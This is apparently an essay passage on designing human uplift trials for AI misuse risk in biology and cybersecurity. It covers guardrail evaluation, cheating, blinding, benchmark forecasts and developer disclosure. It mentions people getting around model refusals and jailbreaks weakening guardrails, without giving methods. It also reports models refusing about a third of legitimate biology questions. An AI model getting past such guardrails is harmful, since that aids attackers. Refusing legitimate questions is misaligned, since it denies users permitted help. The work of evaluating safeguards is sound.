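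Cheating in the guarded group, by contrast, makes the guardrail look weaker. Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the trial, since real users also switch models when one refuses. Researchers should prevent switching if they want to measure the effect of the guardrail by itself, and allow it if they want to measure how much uplift remains in practice.

A course looks less effective than it is if trained people pass on what they learned to friends in the untrained group. Teaching and testing the groups at separate times or places reduces this sharing.

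Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and phones to use, banned homework, and blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results for the internet group. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in that group admitted in an exit survey that they had sometimes used AI to help them study. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions, though others may have used AI without admitting it. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest an amnesty at the end of a trial, so that participants can confess without losing their pay.

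They also suggest excluding participants who broke the rules. Kelly and colleagues would keep them in the main analysis and separately estimate what would have happened if everyone had complied. This seems better, because those who break the rules may be the most determined or the most stuck.

### Who takes part and what they expect

Some people avoid working without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid 57 experienced programmers to work on their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

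Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where programmers expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people. A misuse trial that lost its keenest AI users in this way would underestimate how much an unguarded model helps, and therefore how many successes a guardrail prevents. METR suggests shorter trials, higher pay and tasks that the researchers choose.

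Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and those with the guarded model see it refuse, so their expectations can affect how hard they work. Those who have just finished a course may expect to do well and try harder, which would exaggerate the course's effect unless the other group took an unrelated course of the same length. Participants who know that others have a less restricted model may give up early, which would exaggerate the guardrail's effect. Researchers can reduce both problems by describing the study to everyone in the same words.

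It is easier to keep the graders from knowing who had AI. Participants in the Active Site trial used code names such as "Wise Wolf", and two couriers who did no grading collected the samples and mixed the two groups' together. Written plans are harder to disguise because a grader may recognise a chatbot's style. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the order of the plans and checking that graders agree with each other.

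Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals instead. A volunteer paid by the hour may accept a refusal that an attacker would spend a week trying to get around, so these trials probably overestimate how effective refusals are. They may underestimate the effect of account bans and monitoring, because volunteers have no reason to fear the police. They probably also underestimate the effect of a course on attackers who would keep practising afterwards. Bonuses for success bring volunteers' motives closer to an attacker's, but they also give participants without AI a reason to cheat.

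Differences in AI skill can distort the results of small trials. If three of the ten people with the unguarded model are expert AI users and nobody in the guarded group is, the guardrail will look more effective than it is. Randomising separately within each level of AI experience prevents this. Researchers should also report results by skill level, because a beginners' course will look useless on average if most of the volunteers already know what it teaches.

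### One route out of many

A would-be attacker can choose among many methods, but researchers usually have to pick one, and they have to simplify it. An interviewee who was building practice networks for a cybersecurity trial worried about this simplification: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

Testing only one route is likely to overstate a guardrail's effect if the developer built the guardrail with that route in mind. Suppose that on each of two routes, 5% of people succeed without AI and 17% succeed with AI that has no guardrail. If the guardrail cuts success to 6% on the first route but only to 15% on the second, it removes 92% of the uplift on the first and 17% on the second. A trial of the first route alone would miss this difference. Similarly, a course looks more effective than it is if the test uses examples that the teacher covered in class.

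Paskov and colleagues report a proposal for many organisations to contribute to a shared library of tasks, so that each team could test several routes without designing all the tasks itself. One interviewee also suggested asking experts and decision-makers, before the trial starts, what each possible result would mean for the real risk. This would make it harder for them to dismiss an unwelcome result as irrelevant.

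### Why results go out of date

The small benefit measured in the Active Site trial is a poor guide to what similar novices could do now. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a new analysis of participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND. It found that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that held the novices back. Because models from 2026 gave correct advice more often, some of the difficulty the novices faced in 2025 was temporary.

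Users also change as they practice using AI. If they learn to get around refusals, an old trial will overstate how well the guardrail works now. An old trial of a training course would overstate the course's current benefit if most people had since learned the same skills without it.

The ordinary tools used for comparison also improve. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries to create a group with "ordinary" internet access, so that group searched in a way that many people no longer do. One solution is to use two comparison groups, one without any AI to measure how much AI as a whole adds, and one with the AI tools already widely available to measure how much a new model adds.

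Using only the second comparison is risky because small steps accumulate. If each new model makes people 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, no single release looks alarming, but after four releases they are 3.8 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start. An interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.8 has this weakness.

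Repeating an old study on a new model is expensive because it takes new participants, and repeating it on the old model may be impossible if that model has been withdrawn. Mahato planned to repeat part of his test of biology safeguards on a model from another company, but the model became unavailable before he could collect any data, and the plan he had fixed in advance did not allow a substitute. His study involved no human participants. A trial that needs them and takes months to prepare is more likely to lose its model before it can collect data.

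### The cost and pace of trials

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and needed the full attention of four people for more than a year, according to an article for METR by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors. Four leading models came out while it was running. AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they can't run a trial like this before each release.

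He argues that finding people who can organise a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. He estimates that two well-known sets of biology test questions cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and models soon outperformed experts on most such tests. He also says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. That is true if everyone can use all the models, but measuring the effect of a guardrail requires a separate group. At the trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, a group of 370 would cost $4.6 million, but the actual cost would probably be much lower because most of the costs are fixed.

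Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using cheaper tests for releases in between. If a trial then finds more uplift than expected, the company can tighten its guardrails. He accepts that this isn't safe enough if the company can't reverse the release, if the possible harm before the next trial is intolerable, or if the next trial is too far away. The first condition rules out this approach for open-weight models. The third may matter for closed models too, since Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. When decision-makers need constant evidence, he suggests a continuous trial that recruits new people as new models appear.

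Companies also need time to respond to a trial. Righetti thinks recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build, so he wants companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed. Using them early would also give companies time to reduce false positives.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues, who are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), propose to fill the gaps between trials with a forecast. They would use past trials to fit a regression, a formula that predicts uplift from a model's scores on public tests, or benchmarks:

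U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on that benchmark. In an invented example with one benchmark and a constant, the fitted formula might be U = 0.5 + 0.03 × score. The forecast uplift would be 2.0 for a model that scores 50 and 2.9 for one that scores 80. Developers would run human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast crossed a threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using different benchmarks for different dangers, such as biology exams for biological weapons and coding tests for cyberattacks.

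There is far too little data to forecast uplift from benchmark scores. Their review of public studies contains nine uplift ratios across four kinds of task, and only three are for reconstructing a virus. A formula with two benchmarks and a constant has three coefficients, so it could match those three results exactly even if neither benchmark was related to uplift. A useful forecast would need perhaps 30 results for the same task, from similar volunteers with the same time limit. At two trials a year, with one model in each, collecting them would take 15 years. Trials that gave several models to separate groups would be quicker but would need many more people.

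Guardrails create a different problem, which more data of the same kind wouldn't solve. Benchmarks measure only what a model can do, but a user's uplift also depends on which requests the model refuses. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, got almost the same score on a test of scientific computing. A formula based on that test would predict nearly the same uplift for both, even for cyberattacks, where Fable's guardrails are much stricter.

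Testing the guarded model on dangerous subjects doesn't solve this, because the model can score low either because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. In one of Mahato's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of legitimate biology questions, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. A model that knows 90% of the answers but refuses a third of the questions would score about 60%, the same as a model that answers every question but knows only 60% of the answers. The first model could be much more useful to someone who got past its refusals.

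A developer could forecast the uplift without guardrails and then adjust it:

guarded uplift = 1 + (1 − share of uplift removed) × (unguarded uplift − 1)

If the unguarded uplift is 2.9 and a guardrail removes 58% of the excess over 1, the guarded uplift is 1 + 0.42 × 1.9, or about 1.8. But the 58% has to be measured in a trial of the guardrail, and it can change whenever the company retrains a classifier or someone shares a new jailbreak. Benchmarks might therefore reduce the number of trials needed for new models, but they can't replace trials of guardrails.

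### What researchers report and what developers withhold

The word "uplift" can mislead because organizations use it differently. Kelly and colleagues found that RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next. A statement that a model gives "no uplift" could therefore mean either that it doesn't improve human performance or that it is no better than the previous version.

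Their guidelines for trials of AI contain 33 recommendations. Before a trial, researchers should register their main outcome and planned analysis, and explain how they expect AI to help and what might go wrong. Afterwards, they should report the size and uncertainty of the effect, any harm to participants, and any departure from the plan. They should also disclose their funding, including any free access from a company whose model they tested.

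The Active Site trial shows why departures from the plan matter. After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach it. They did this before they knew who was in which group, and they reported it. If they had changed the threshold after seeing the results and not reported it, readers would have had good reason to distrust them.

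Kelly and colleagues also set out four levels of openness: researchers state what they did, then share their data and materials, then have an independent party check them, and finally have other teams reanalyse the data and repeat the study. Kelly and colleagues cite research on the social and behavioural sciences in which only 34% of reanalyses closely matched the original estimate, and effects were typically less than half as large when other teams repeated the study. One encouraging trial of a guardrail is therefore weak grounds for relying on it. The guidelines are also untested, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, and small teams may lack the resources to follow them all.

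Developers often publish much less than this. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that readers of the safety reports released with new models often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week. The interviewees expected three of the 16 studies they discussed never to be published because of security or commercial concerns.

Security is a strong reason to withhold the full task, the best plans and any description of where a guardrail failed, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of participants, the time limit, the model version and the success rate in each group. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that ten people had two days, but without such facts nobody outside the company can judge the result. Governments may then trust a guardrail that doesn't work or impose unnecessary rules, and other research teams may repeat earlier mistakes.

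Commercial secrecy is harder to defend when a company cites a trial as evidence that its model is safe to release. The company may have good reasons to hide how a classifier works, but they don't justify withholding the number of people the classifier stopped.

Hong and colleagues show that a team can publish a great deal about a sensitive subject. They released their registered plan, statistical methods and analysis code after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts approved publication. Two of the trial's funders, including an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that board. The paper discloses this, but a board without funders would be more independent.

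The four levels of openness don't fit private review by vetted experts well. A trial that can't share its materials openly seems to stop at the first level, even if government experts have examined everything. One interviewee said researchers can protect their right to publish by writing it into the contract, but a team that needs a company's unguarded model for its trial may not be able to insist on that.
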